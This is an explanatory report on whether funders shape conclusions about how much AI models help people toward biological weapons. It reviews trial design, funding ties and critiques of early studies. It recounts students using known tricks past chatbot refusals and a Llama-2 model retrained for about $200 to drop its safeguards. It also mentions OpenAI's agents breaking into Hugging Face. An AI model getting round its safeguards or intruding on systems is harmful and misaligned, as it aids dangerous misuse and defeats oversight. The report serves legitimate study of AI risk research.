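# Whether conclusions about AI bio uplift track their funding sources

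## What bio uplift means and who pays to measure it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain virology papers, plan experiments and suggest why an experiment failed. The same help could in principle go to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. Researchers at AI companies, universities, think tanks and government institutes have tried for the past few years to measure how much help the models give. AI companies use the results when deciding which safeguards a new model needs.

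Part of the money for this work comes from donors who already thought that advanced AI or engineered pandemics might cause a catastrophe, and some critics say those donors get the findings they pay for. The capture hypothesis is the claim that conclusions about AI bio uplift follow the interests or beliefs of those who fund the research. A funding effect, meaning a measured association between who pays for a study and what it finds or concludes, would support this hypothesis. But researchers also tend to find what they already believe, whoever pays, which is called an allegiance effect. The two effects are hard to tell apart when donors choose grantees who share their outlook.

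### Measuring the help

Bio uplift is how much better people do at a biological task with AI than with other resources, usually the internet alone. Suppose researchers randomly split 200 people with no laboratory training into two groups of 100. Both groups can use the internet, but only one can also use an AI model. If 30 people in the AI group and 20 in the internet-only group complete the task, the uplift is 10 percentage points as a difference, or 1.5 as a ratio.

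The same result can look much larger or smaller depending on which figure an author leads with. If 1 person in 100 succeeds with the internet and 3 in 100 succeed with AI, the ratio is 3 and the difference is 2 percentage points, so the headline "AI triples success" would be accurate even though only two more people in 100 succeed.

The internet-only group is the control group. Without it, the researchers in the first example would see only thirty successes and might credit them all to the AI, although about twenty people would probably have succeeded anyway. The result also depends on what the control group may use. The AI looks more helpful if that group has no internet access, and less helpful if it has a search engine that writes AI summaries.

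Some well-known tests have no such group because they have no human users. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, built the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions on which researchers compare a model's score with that of human virologists. According to its *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*, Open Philanthropy funded a study in March 2025 of how experts do on the test as a group, a tougher comparison than virologists working alone. A model that beats the experts clearly knows a lot of virology, but only an experiment with people can show whether a novice with that model would get further than a novice with a search engine.

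A null result means that a test detected no statistically significant difference, but it is easy to misread as proof that the difference is zero. In the example of twenty successes against thirty, the usual 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects compatible with the data) runs from about −2 to +22 percentage points. That range includes zero, so the researchers would report a null result. But a true difference of 20 points, which would mean that AI doubles the success rate, is as far from the observed 10 points as zero is, so the data support a doubling as much as they support no effect.

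The imaginary trial is underpowered, meaning that it has too few participants or too few successes to reliably detect the effect it looked for. If AI raised success from 20% to 30%, a trial with 100 people per group would detect the rise a little more than a third of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 290 people per group. Participants, supervisors and laboratory space all cost money, so a funder can affect how informative a trial is without altering the data.

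Measured uplift also depends on the kind of task. People do in silico tasks, such as answering questions or planning an experiment, on a computer or on paper. They do wet-lab tasks by hand in a laboratory with biological material. In silico tasks are cheaper and easier to repeat with each new model, and a language model should help most with them because the product is text. Wet-lab work requires tacit knowledge, which is practical skill learned by doing and is hard to convey in writing. A model can therefore help someone a great deal with in silico tasks but only a little in the laboratory. A study of one kind of task does not refute a study of the other, and anyone who compares a safety-funded computer test with a government laboratory trial may mistake a difference between tasks for a difference between funders.

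### What counts as a conclusion

People who argue about whether funding shapes "conclusions" often mean different things by the word. In the narrowest sense, a conclusion is the measured result, such as 30 successes with AI and 20 without among 200 novices, with an interval around the difference. It can also mean the interpretation of that result. "We found no significant benefit" and "AI may raise novices' success by half" are both defensible interpretations of these numbers, but they would lead to very different news stories.

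A policy recommendation also depends on estimates that no uplift trial can provide, such as how many people would attempt an attack, how much harm a successful attack would cause, and how much useful research tighter restrictions would obstruct. AI companies face similar questions when they set a capability threshold, the level of model ability at which a company's safety framework requires stronger safeguards. Two companies could accept the same trial data and still set different thresholds because they disagree about how much risk to tolerate while the evidence is thin.

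Funding could affect each layer to a different degree. A count of successes is fairly hard to bias if the researchers assign people at random and fix the scoring in advance. The wording of an abstract is easier to bias, and a donor who wants a particular policy recommendation can fund people who already support it. Donors also influence what gets measured by choosing which experiments to fund. So evidence that funding affects recommendations would not show whether the underlying measurements are sound.

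### Who pays, and what they might want

Critics of the funding usually have in mind safety philanthropy, meaning donors who fund work on catastrophic risks from AI or biology. The chief one is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Sentinel Bio, a smaller grantmaker, focuses on biological catastrophes. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, puts Coefficient's giving to date at $7 billion and its expected giving for 2026 at $2 billion. Most of the money came from the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. These totals include global health and farm animal welfare, so they are a poor guide to how much goes to biosecurity or AI.

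Coefficient held its view of AI long before anyone ran an uplift trial. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that the organisation took up AI safety about ten years ago because it saw a low probability of a very large outcome. Berger also said that its early bets had "aged really well", which suggests that its reputation depends partly on the danger being real. But a donor that could spend the same money on malaria also has reason to want to know if a risk is small.

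AI companies pay for tests of their own models, and they can benefit from either result. A finding of low uplift lets a company release a model sooner and with fewer restrictions. A finding of high uplift makes the model look powerful and may support rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. Companies also pay jointly. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work. That October they announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million, to which the Packard and McGovern foundations, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn also contributed. Grants from the fund therefore come from several kinds of funder, including Tallinn, who is both a long-standing donor to AI safety and an early investor in Anthropic.

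Governments want warning of threats, and they have intelligence and laboratories that private groups lack. Most of them also want a thriving AI industry, and their testers often need a company's cooperation to examine a model before release. Berger told Smith that government AI institutes have had trouble keeping staff, and that philanthropy can build expertise that regulators may later hire. If they do, some government assessors will have gained their expertise through funding from safety donors.

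General foundations such as Packard have broad charitable aims and no obvious stake in whether bio uplift turns out to be large, which makes the research they fund an attractive comparison. But a foundation with little expertise in the subject may rely on advisers from the safety-funded groups.

More money is coming from the AI companies' own shares. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, which came to $112 billion at the price of the company's November 2026 stock market listing. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company is also committing 5% of its shares to its own giving fund, subject to stockholder approval. That would be about $75 billion at the listing's $1.5 trillion valuation. The fund is a wholly owned company rather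 than an independent charity, so any study it paid for would be company-funded.

Very little of this wealth can have influenced existing uplift research. Pollard notes that many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. But the expectation of future gifts could still affect how a nonprofit behaves today. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' market value.

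The sums below differ enormously, and the grants that most directly fund measurement of what AI can do in biology are the smallest. ProPublica's figures come from the tax filings of Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation.

| Payer and recipient | Sum | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's co-founders, recipients undecided | $112 billion pledged | Charity in general | Pollard |
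| Coefficient Giving, all grantees | $7 billion to date | All causes | Smith |
| Good Ventures, all grantees | $377 million, year to June 2024 | All causes | ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* |
| Coefficient Giving to Redwood Research | $36 million, November 2025 | AI safety research | Smith |
| Open Philanthropy to SecureBio | $4 million over three years | General support | Open Philanthropy |
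| Open Philanthropy to SecureBio | $3.43 million | Genetic sequencing to detect pandemics | Open Philanthropy |
| Open Philanthropy to SecureBio | $37,000 | Expert scores on the virology test | Open Philanthropy |
| Open Philanthropy to SecureBio | $18,550 | Public dashboard of AI models' biology scores | Open Philanthropy |

### Why studies are hard to sort by funder

The SecureBio grants show how a funding statement can be true but misleading. The two grants for AI measurement total $55,550, less than 1% of the roughly $7.5 million across all four grants. A paper could declare only its $37,000 project grant, though its authors might work for an organisation that received a hundred times as much in general support from the same donor. Open Philanthropy also filed the $37,000 under AI risk rather than biosecurity, so someone who searched only the biosecurity programme would miss it.

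Open Philanthropy began as the giving vehicle for Good Ventures, then became Coefficient Giving and now also advises other donors. Papers that separately acknowledge Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving may therefore have been funded from the same fortune. A future Coefficient grant may contain money from several donors, including Anthropic's founders, but Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

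Many studies have more than one funder, including the laboratory trial that the research group Active Site published in February 2026. Other work depends on one organisation for salaries and another for access. For example, when OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help analyse the breach. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient eight months earlier.

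People also move between these organisations. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 and later joined Anthropic, Fortune (2025) reported. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and led the 2026 rewrite of the company's safety framework, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (March 2026). Jacob Trefethen went from Coefficient to the OpenAI Foundation to lead its work on AI for disease prevention and treatment. These ties mean that funders, companies and independent evaluators are less separate than those labels suggest, though they don't show that anyone altered a finding.

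Evaluators have responded with different rules. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies. Three other safety nonprofits had no published policy on gifts from those companies' employees. Transformer also has a stake, because its main funder is Coefficient, as its article discloses. The article also reports Coefficient's admission that it holds "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety. That concentration makes the capture hypothesis harder to test, because detecting a funding effect requires comparison with a decent number of similar studies that had other funders.

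The most contentious link is a block of Anthropic shares. Moskovitz was one of the company's earliest investors and a non-voting observer on its board. The New York Times reported on 19 November 2026 that he and Tuna had moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 to avoid profiting personally from its sale (excerpted in Jacobine, 2026, *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*). The newspaper put the stake's value in the billions of dollars. Moskovitz and Tuna's spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

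Two months earlier, the critic Bass (2026) had alleged in a social media post that the nonprofit was Good Ventures. Bass valued the stake at more than $7.7 billion, up from $500 million early in 2025, and called it the majority of the foundation's portfolio. Good Ventures is a natural guess, since Tuna is its president and Moskovitz its treasurer. The transfer to a nonprofit is well supported, but the public record does not confirm which nonprofit received the stake. The tax data that ProPublica publishes run only to June 2024, before the transfer, and give total assets of $7.94 billion without listing holdings. If those other assets held steady, a $7.7 billion stake would be about half of the total, so Bass's "majority" is possible but unproven.

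Even a confirmed holding would not show which findings the holder prefers. Evidence of high uplift might lower the value of Anthropic's shares by leading to costly restrictions, or raise it by making the company's models look powerful. Moskovitz told the New York Times that the couple had invested "to promote safety, not racing" and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down.

For each study below, this report records every funder the authors declare, the authors' employers, and any known institutional grants to those employers, including grants that did not pay for the study itself. This is fairer than using a single label taken from a paper's acknowledgements, which would miss most of these ties. A study with more than one kind of payer counts as mixed, even if one payer gave most of the money. The rule is deliberately broad, so a SecureBio paper counts as having safety-philanthropy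 backing whether its project grant was $37,000 or nothing. Because the rule treats a small institutional grant the same as full sponsorship, the report also records the size of each tie where that has been published.

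## The case that safety money shapes the findings

The blogger 1a3orn gave the most detailed version of the capture hypothesis in *Propaganda or Science* (2023), arguing that Open Philanthropy was funding research "always going to give the same result no matter the state of the world" and that other grantees then cited this research as if it settled the matter. This could happen without anyone inventing data. If 1a3orn is right, the number of papers warning about AI and bioweapons is almost no evidence of danger, because there would be just as many if the models were harmless.

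The essay appeared in early November 2023, while governments were deciding how to treat open models. A company that releases an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Anyone can then run a copy or retrain it to drop its safeguards, and the company cannot withdraw it. In a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues had argued that some future models would be too dangerous to release this way, partly because they might help people make biological weapons. The blogger 1a3orn followed up every citation on biological risk they could find in that paper.

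### Where the footnotes led

1a3orn wanted evidence on whether a language model gives people anything they could not easily get from a search engine or a textbook, and on whether missing information is what stops people from making biological weapons. The physics of the atomic bomb is in textbooks, but refined uranium is very hard to get. If know-how is likewise a small part of the difficulty with biological weapons, even a perfect AI tutor would remove only that part.

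Some of the sources Seger and colleagues cited came from AI companies. They cited OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-4 to show that the model could re-engineer harmful compounds, but the closest passage 1a3orn could find concerned compounds already available online, which is poor evidence of an advantage over the internet. They also cited an Anthropic blog post and testimony to Congress by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which did address uplift. Anthropic judged that a model without safeguards could speed up a bad actor's work compared with the internet alone, probably by a small amount in 2023 but soon by more.

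Anthropic based this claim on more than 150 hours of testing, for which it hired the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific (Matsakis 2023, *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*). Anthropic published none of the data, so outsiders could not tell how the experts would have done with 150 hours of searching instead. 1a3orn still rated this the best evidence in the set, and it came from a company rather than a grantee of Open Philanthropy.

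Jonas Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) is a research paper that reports no experiment. Sandbrink suggested ways a chatbot might have helped past weapons programmes, but called it an open question how much better chatbots are than search engines at teaching such material. Seger and colleagues cited the paper to support the statement that powerful models could make known biological weapons easier for non-experts to obtain. The word "could" makes that statement defensible, but a reader who trusted the footnote would expect more than speculation and a call for further research.

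That left one experiment, a class exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which 1a3orn repeatedly found cited. Sandbrink had cited it, as had the Center for AI Safety in a survey of catastrophic risks from AI, and the organisers of a biosecurity meeting whose statement Seger and colleagues also used. Someone who read all these documents might think several groups had tested the question, when only one had.

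1a3orn then looked at the funding. Open Philanthropy had given money to GovAI, the Center for AI Safety, Sandbrink, the think tank behind the biosecurity meeting, and SecureBio, where two of the class exercise's authors worked. The grants ranged from $77,000 to at least $5 million. The blogger offered two explanations. Open Philanthropy may have sincerely wanted to know whether open models were dangerous and failed to notice that the experiments had no control group. Or it may have got "what they paid for and what they wanted", research just good enough for a footnote supporting restrictions its grantees already favoured. 1a3orn allowed that the truth might lie in between.

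The pattern is real but is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the grants went to organisations rather than to these particular papers, and 1a3orn did not show that the donor had asked for any of them. The sample was also small, consisting of the biological footnotes of one policy paper and one later experiment. 1a3orn treated the policy paper as representative because people in AI policy had praised it. A commenter pointed out that these people were all co-authors of the paper, and one of them added that the remarks 1a3orn linked to did not praise it. The essay also has no control group, since hardly any comparable papers in 2023 had other funders.

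### The class exercise and the hackathon

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) is a widely cited paper that describes a one-hour experiment with non-scientist students and instructors. They worked in three groups of three or four, and each group tried to get GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and several other chatbots to explain how someone might cause a pandemic. By the end of the hour, the chatbots had named four viruses that experts regard as potential pandemic threats and had given advice on acquiring them. Two groups used well-known tricks to get past occasional refusals, and the third met no refusals.

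Soice and colleagues acknowledged that this was "a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments". They worked from the groups' own reports, without detailed records, and the students had already heard experts talk about deliberate pandemics. The students could use search engines on their own devices, but no group worked with a search engine alone. The exercise therefore showed what information a curious student could get from chatbots in 2023, but it did not measure bio uplift, because nobody knows how far the same students would have got in an hour without the chatbots.

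The paper nonetheless said its results suggest that language models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as they are credibly identified". It acknowledged that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic, mainly because little is publicly known about which viruses could cause one. It recommended that outside experts test any model larger than GPT-3 before its public release, that developers remove the most dangerous virology papers from training data, and that suppliers screen all synthetic DNA orders. The paper has no funding statement. Its known tie to safety philanthropy is SecureBio, which Emily Soice and the senior author, Kevin Esvelt, both listed as an affiliation.

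Open Philanthropy paid directly for the group's next study, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023), which came out four months later. The group recruited 17 people for a hackathon, from complete novices to graduate students in biology, and gave them one to three hours to work out how someone could obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The researchers chose that virus because most people today have some immunity to it, which makes it a poor weapon.

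Participants put their questions to two versions of Llama-2-70B, then the largest open model, and made their pretended malicious purpose as obvious as they could. The "Base" version kept the safeguards of its developer, Meta. Outside developers had retrained the "Spicy" version to ignore those safeguards for about $200, compared with the estimated $5 million Meta spent training the original. Gopal and colleagues then compared the chat logs with a private checklist of the information a person would need.

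The Base model almost always refused to help, while the Spicy model nearly always tried to. All but one of the participants found the Spicy model much more useful. None of them obtained all the information on the checklist for any route to the virus, though one came very close. The researchers questioned the Spicy model themselves about what participants had missed, and found that it could supply the missing information if asked the right question. Their questioning tested what information the model could provide, but it shows little about what a novice would get out of it.

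The hackathon compared a model with safeguards to a model without them, which shows the effect of removing the safeguards. To measure uplift, Gopal and colleagues would have needed a group that worked with a search engine alone. None of the 17 participants with AI obtained a complete set of information, so a comparison with that group could not have favoured AI on this strictest outcome. It might have favoured AI on the partial scores.

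They concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models "will trigger the proliferation of capabilities sufficient to acquire pandemic agents", however good the original safeguards. They thought the models of 2023 were arguably not yet that dangerous. They wanted developers who release weights to be liable for any catastrophe above a set size and to insure against it, but they did not propose a ban. One critic answered that compulsory insurance would amount to a ban in practice.

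A co-author who posts online as a g replied to critics of the hackathon paper and conceded several points. The team had discussed a search-only control before the event and decided against it. The co-author agreed that the paper does not show that current open models significantly raise the risk from non-experts. 1a3orn had also complained that the hackathon was irrelevant if the real argument concerned future models, and the co-author called this "not unreasonable". The co-author added that the point about non-experts would have been less clear to policymakers if it had rested only on what experts had tried themselves. The answer is candid, but it makes the hackathon sound at least partly like a demonstration for policymakers.

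The co-author still defended the claim about future models, arguing that people value language models as cheap tutors even when the facts are already in print, and that the tutors will get better. The co-author also asked whether people who were confident that models would not help with bioweapons would bet that models would have roughly no effect on pharmaceutical research over the next three to ten years. That is a good challenge to anyone who thinks AI will transform medicine but be useless for weapons. 1a3orn replied that the reasoning proves too much. The blogger took the paragraph in which Gopal and colleagues defended their conclusion, replaced language models with Google search, and pointed out that few readers would see the result as a reason to outlaw search engines. The prediction about future models may well be right, but the hackathon added little support for it.

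### The charge in Washington

About three weeks before 1a3orn's essay, Politico made a broader accusation in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). It reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the story for Fortune, described the donor as "covertly wielding influence across Washington". The main critics in the Politico story were the AI researcher Deborah Raji and the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian. They feared that talk of human extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and privacy, and that licences for advanced AI would protect the largest companies. Neither disputed a measurement of bio uplift.

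Open Philanthropy gave RAND, a think tank that advises the US government, $15.5 million that spring, most of it for biosecurity. In September, RAND's Jeff Alstott warned a Senate panel about AI and biosecurity, and Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". RAND told Politico that it has strict rules to stop funders from influencing its analysis and that the grants had no bearing on its recommendations. Alstott was already circulating a plan to license advanced AI in April, the month of the first grant, so it is more likely that Open Philanthropy funded someone who already held these views than that its grants produced them.

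In October 2023 RAND published an interim report saying that language models could assist in planning and carrying out a biological attack. The technology site DailyAI criticized the report that December in *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body*, which called RAND's research "fearmongering" and said Open Philanthropy's grants were the motive. But RAND's completed trial, published in January 2024, reported a null result.

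In mid-December 2023, members of the House of Representatives sent a letter to NIST, the government's standards agency. NIST was setting up an AI Safety Institute, and RAND was expected to receive some of the research money. According to DailyAI's article *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, the lawmakers asked NIST to hold AI safety research to the usual standards of scientific merit and transparency. An unnamed policy professional asked in the same article how RAND could take money from both Open Philanthropy and the government. The lawmakers and the policy professional raised a fair question about research quality and conflicts of interest, but neither identified a false finding.

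Later versions of the argument moved further from biology. In a Senate Commerce Committee letter (2024), Senator Ted Cruz demanded to know what part RAND had played in drafting President Biden's executive order on AI. Cruz cited RAND's grants from Open Philanthropy, which he wrongly called "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Moskovitz and Tuna. The letter dealt mainly with censorship and regulation and did not mention bioweapons. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, popularised the phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" for safety donors and the groups they fund.

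In September 2026 the Trump administration attacked effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many AI safety researchers and donors. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) quotes a Department of War post that read "Americanism, not effective altruism" and a Pentagon official who called the movement's ideology "dangerous". These attacks came during a fight over AI regulation and the risk of human extinction, and did not concern whether any particular biology trial was sound. In October the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt published a map of the funding behind AI safety groups. Such a map can show who received money, but not whether the money changed anyone's results.

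The critics also disagree about whose interests the money serves. Raji and Cruz thought it helped the biggest AI companies by burdening their smaller rivals, while Trump's officials see the same people as an obstacle to American AI. 1a3orn thought the donor wanted to restrict open models, which would help some companies and hurt others. This disagreement makes it hard to test whether donors got the findings they wanted.

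### Five ways money could act

Critics often fail to distinguish between several ways money might affect research. A donor can choose the topic, choose the researchers, influence how they design a study, encourage them to hold back unwelcome results, or reward a slanted interpretation of sound results. The evidence from 2023 is much better for some of these than for others.

Donors can influence the topic most easily, because a donor who pays for work on AI and bioweapons will get papers about AI and bioweapons. 1a3orn complained that nobody had properly weighed the possible benefits of open models, in cancer research for example, against the added risk. Grantees denied taking instructions. One commenter had worked for a year and a half at a research organisation with Open Philanthropy funding and could recall only one project that the donor had asked for. They guessed that researchers had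 picked a subject that the AI safety community found exciting. That may well be true, but Open Philanthropy also funded much of that community, so the effect on which papers exist could be similar. A one-sided choice of topics would leave large gaps in the literature without making any individual result false.

A funder can also shape findings more subtly, through its choice of researchers. Open Philanthropy did not have to persuade Esvelt of the danger, because in 2022, before either of the MIT experiments, he had published a paper subtitled "Preparing for a future in which thousands can release new pandemics". A donor who funds someone with that record can expect alarming conclusions without asking for them, simply because researchers tend to reach findings that fit their existing views (an allegiance effect).

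But Open Philanthropy also funded a paper that takes the opposite view. *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (Montague 2023, PhilSci Archive no. 22539), which a commenter on 1a3orn's essay pointed to, plays down AI's part in biological risk. In the acknowledgements, Montague credits Open Philanthropy grants with supporting the work.

Michael Montague, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins and Oxford, argued that the hardest part of creating a new pandemic weapon is finding out how it would spread in the real world. That depends mostly on the surroundings and only slightly on the agent's biology. In Montague's view, even a superintelligent AI could not calculate the answer, because nobody has enough data. The only way to find out is repeated testing, on a scale that individuals and small groups cannot afford. Montague concluded that governments should worry less about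 restricting access to biotechnology and more about detecting large, well-funded programmes. Synthetic DNA screening, which Esvelt's group wanted to make universal, was one of the controls that Montague thought would achieve little. Montague thanked Esvelt in the acknowledgements for "numerous stimulating and cordial disagreements".

This is strong evidence against the claim that Open Philanthropy funds only alarming conclusions. It is weaker evidence against the milder claim that its grantees tend toward such conclusions, since one paper cannot show what the others usually find. Montague's paper also makes a theoretical argument and does not measure uplift, and it mainly concerns new agents, whereas the hackathon participants were looking for a known virus.

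1a3orn had cited a paper by an Oxford researcher as good news that the safety community was ignoring. The researcher thought that developing a weapon was a far bigger obstacle than acquiring basic knowledge. The paper was probably Montague's, and if so, the same donor funded some of the blogger's best evidence against the alarming studies. Matsakis also quoted Montague as one of the biosecurity specialists whose doubts AI researchers had overlooked, and did not mention who had funded the work. Readers are more likely to check who funded a paper when they already distrust its conclusion.

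1a3orn's criticism of the study design holds up well. Neither experiment had a search-only control group, so neither could have shown that chatbots add nothing beyond internet search. The claim that the result never varies is slightly too strong, because the hackathon could have produced a disappointing result for the Spicy model. In one respect it did, since nobody obtained all the information. Gopal and colleagues reported this plainly, then said that future models would do better. There is no sign that Open Philanthropy had a say in the decision to leave out a control group. Small teams without an interested donor leave out control groups too, especially when they want to warn people quickly.

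There is less evidence about selective reporting, because unpublished results are hard to find. But Soice and colleagues wrote that they had "judged the results to be concerning enough to warrant publication", which suggests they might not have published their classroom exercise if the chatbots had been useless. If researchers publish informal tests only when the results worry them, the literature will look alarming even if every paper in it is honest.

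Secrecy makes this harder to check. Gopal and colleagues withheld the full chat logs and the details of their checklist because publishing them might help an attacker, though they offered more of the logs to readers with a legitimate interest. A SecureBio employee commented under 1a3orn's essay that biosecurity researchers often hold evidence they think is too dangerous to share, which makes their views easier to understand, but that someone who has misread secret evidence is still wrong. 1a3orn replied that people who want laws passed based on secret evidence should be beyond reproach in everything they do show, and should pay critics they trust to examine the rest. That seems a reasonable thing to ask of people who want the public to believe in a risk without seeing all the evidence, and an outside review of the checklist would not have revealed it to attackers.

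The best evidence of slant is how others used the class exercise. The Center for AI Safety cited it for the claim that chatbots can provide step-by-step instructions for creating deadly pathogens. Soice and colleagues had written that the students did not have time to ask a chatbot to walk them through a protocol, and that the detailed instructions were in existing scientific papers. One Open Philanthropy grantee thus made a stronger claim than another had, though enthusiastic citation of weak studies is common in fields with no such donor.

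Seger and colleagues were more careful in their GovAI paper than 1a3orn's summary suggests. Commenters pointed to a footnote saying that the paper does not claim existing models are already too risky. Seger and colleagues asked developers to assess each model and be willing to keep it closed if the risks outweighed the benefits. 1a3orn accepted that the essay should have paid more attention to the difference between current and future models, but thought the paper inconsistently paired factual claims about some distant model with policies that should start soon.

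1a3orn also searched for the Oxford paper on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where much of the debate about AI safety takes place, and on the website of the author's own institute, but found no mention of it. If it was Montague's paper, that may be partly because it was so recent. But by then Open Philanthropy had helped fund work on both sides of the argument, and policy papers were citing only the alarming side.

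## Rival explanations and what each one predicts

The capture hypothesis predicts that policy papers will cite only alarming studies, but they would also do so if those studies were right, or if everyone who wrote policy papers already thought AI was dangerous. Evidence favours capture only if it would be more surprising under the other explanations. The serious alternatives are that findings follow the evidence, that researchers and funders share beliefs so nobody has to apply pressure, and that company interests matter more than philanthropy.

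### Different tests give different answers

Researchers may just be reporting what they found. In silico and wet-lab tests can disagree without either being wrong. Models also improve, so a null result with a model from 2023 and a large uplift with a model from 2026 could both be correct.

Even honest studies could produce an apparent funding effect. Suppose safety donors mostly pay for cheap in silico tests of the newest models, while governments mostly pay for laboratory trials, which take so long that the models are out of date when the results appear. The safety-funded findings would look more alarming, even if both groups of researchers would get the same results from the same test. Ruling this out would require comparing studies with similar tasks, participants, models and control groups. If findings depend on the evidence rather than the funder, the gap between differently funded studies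 should shrink as the studies become more alike, and estimates of uplift should rise as models improve, whoever pays.

This explanation is hard to refute because no two uplift studies are identical, so a defender can always point to some difference. Funders can also influence the design. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* (Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero, 2016) cites research on trials comparing one statin (a cholesterol-lowering drug) with another. The results favoured whichever drug the sponsor made. Two statins can't each be better than the other, but each trial could still be accurate about its own comparison if, for instance, the sponsor chose a low dose of its competitor's drug. A safety donor could likewise get alarming but accurate results by paying only for the tests on which AI does best.

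### Shared beliefs can replace pressure

Donors may have funded people who already agreed with them, as seems likely for Esvelt and Alstott. If so, money affects who can afford to work on the question but not what they conclude. If Open Philanthropy had turned Esvelt down, he would presumably have held the same views but had fewer staff to help publish them.

This explanation is close to the milder versions of the capture hypothesis, in which a donor shapes the literature by choosing the researchers. The explanations differ on what would happen if the same researchers got their money elsewhere. If donors apply pressure, a researcher who moved to a government grant should become less alarmed, and rules that keep funders away from the analysis should help. If beliefs are responsible, the researcher would reach the same conclusions with the government grant, and having people who disagree design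 a study together would be more useful than such rules.

Shared beliefs may also be correct. The evidence has led nearly everyone who studies lung cancer to believe that smoking causes it. Strong beliefs do not always favour alarm. *Action game experimental evidence for effects on aggression and visuospatial cognition*, a paper on video games, describes "crusade bias" among scholars who fear a new medium and "savior bias" among those who are excited by it. Both groups can overestimate effects in good faith. A scientist who hopes that open models will speed up cancer research may be too quick to dismiss the danger, even if no company or donor is involved.

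### Companies can want either answer

AI companies control much of what outsiders need to study their products. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that technology companies generate and hold the data and also pay for much of the research that might lead to their regulation. This combination is unusual among global problems. A safety donor can pay for a trial, but only the developer of a closed model can provide a version without safeguards.

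Only 9% of papers at top AI conferences had industry funding in 2022, up from 0.6% in 1998, according to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025). But companies also employ researchers and lend them models and computing power, which a count of grants does not include.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that an industry facing regulation benefits from denying risks and delaying action. The paper criticises an earlier article on AI policy that did not disclose the for-profit ties of five of its seventeen authors. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research. If company interests usually work this way, they would make the literature too reassuring, which is the opposite of what critics of safety philanthropy allege.

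But a company can also gain from a finding of high uplift, so company bias can explain any result. It makes a prediction only if someone states in advance which result a particular company wants.

Mandrioli and colleagues grouped 31 reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect people's weight by who had funded them. The sweetener industry had funded four, and all four reached conclusions favourable to sweeteners. Competitors in the sugar and water industries had funded another four, and all of those were unfavourable. Of the 23 reviews with no declared industry funding, 15 were favourable. If the researchers had put all eight industry reviews in one group, they would have counted 4 of 8 as favourable, compared with 15 of 23, and might have concluded that industry money made little difference. Anyone who sorts uplift studies into "company" and "other" could make the same mistake.

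### How other fields look for a funding effect

Medicine has the most experience with this problem. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes the usual method, in which analysts collect trials of similar drugs, sort them by declared funder and compare the outcomes. The method works because most trials declare their funding and many are similar enough to compare.

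The largest summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. It combined 75 papers covering more than 8,000 trials of drugs and medical devices. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 industry-sponsored studies would.

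The bias in drug-company research is real but modest. Drug companies have far more obvious interests at stake than a charitable foundation does, yet the research they fund is far from giving the same answer regardless of the facts. Part of the difference in results may come from companies dropping weak drugs before the expensive trials rather than from bias, though the statin comparisons suggest that this doesn't explain all of it.

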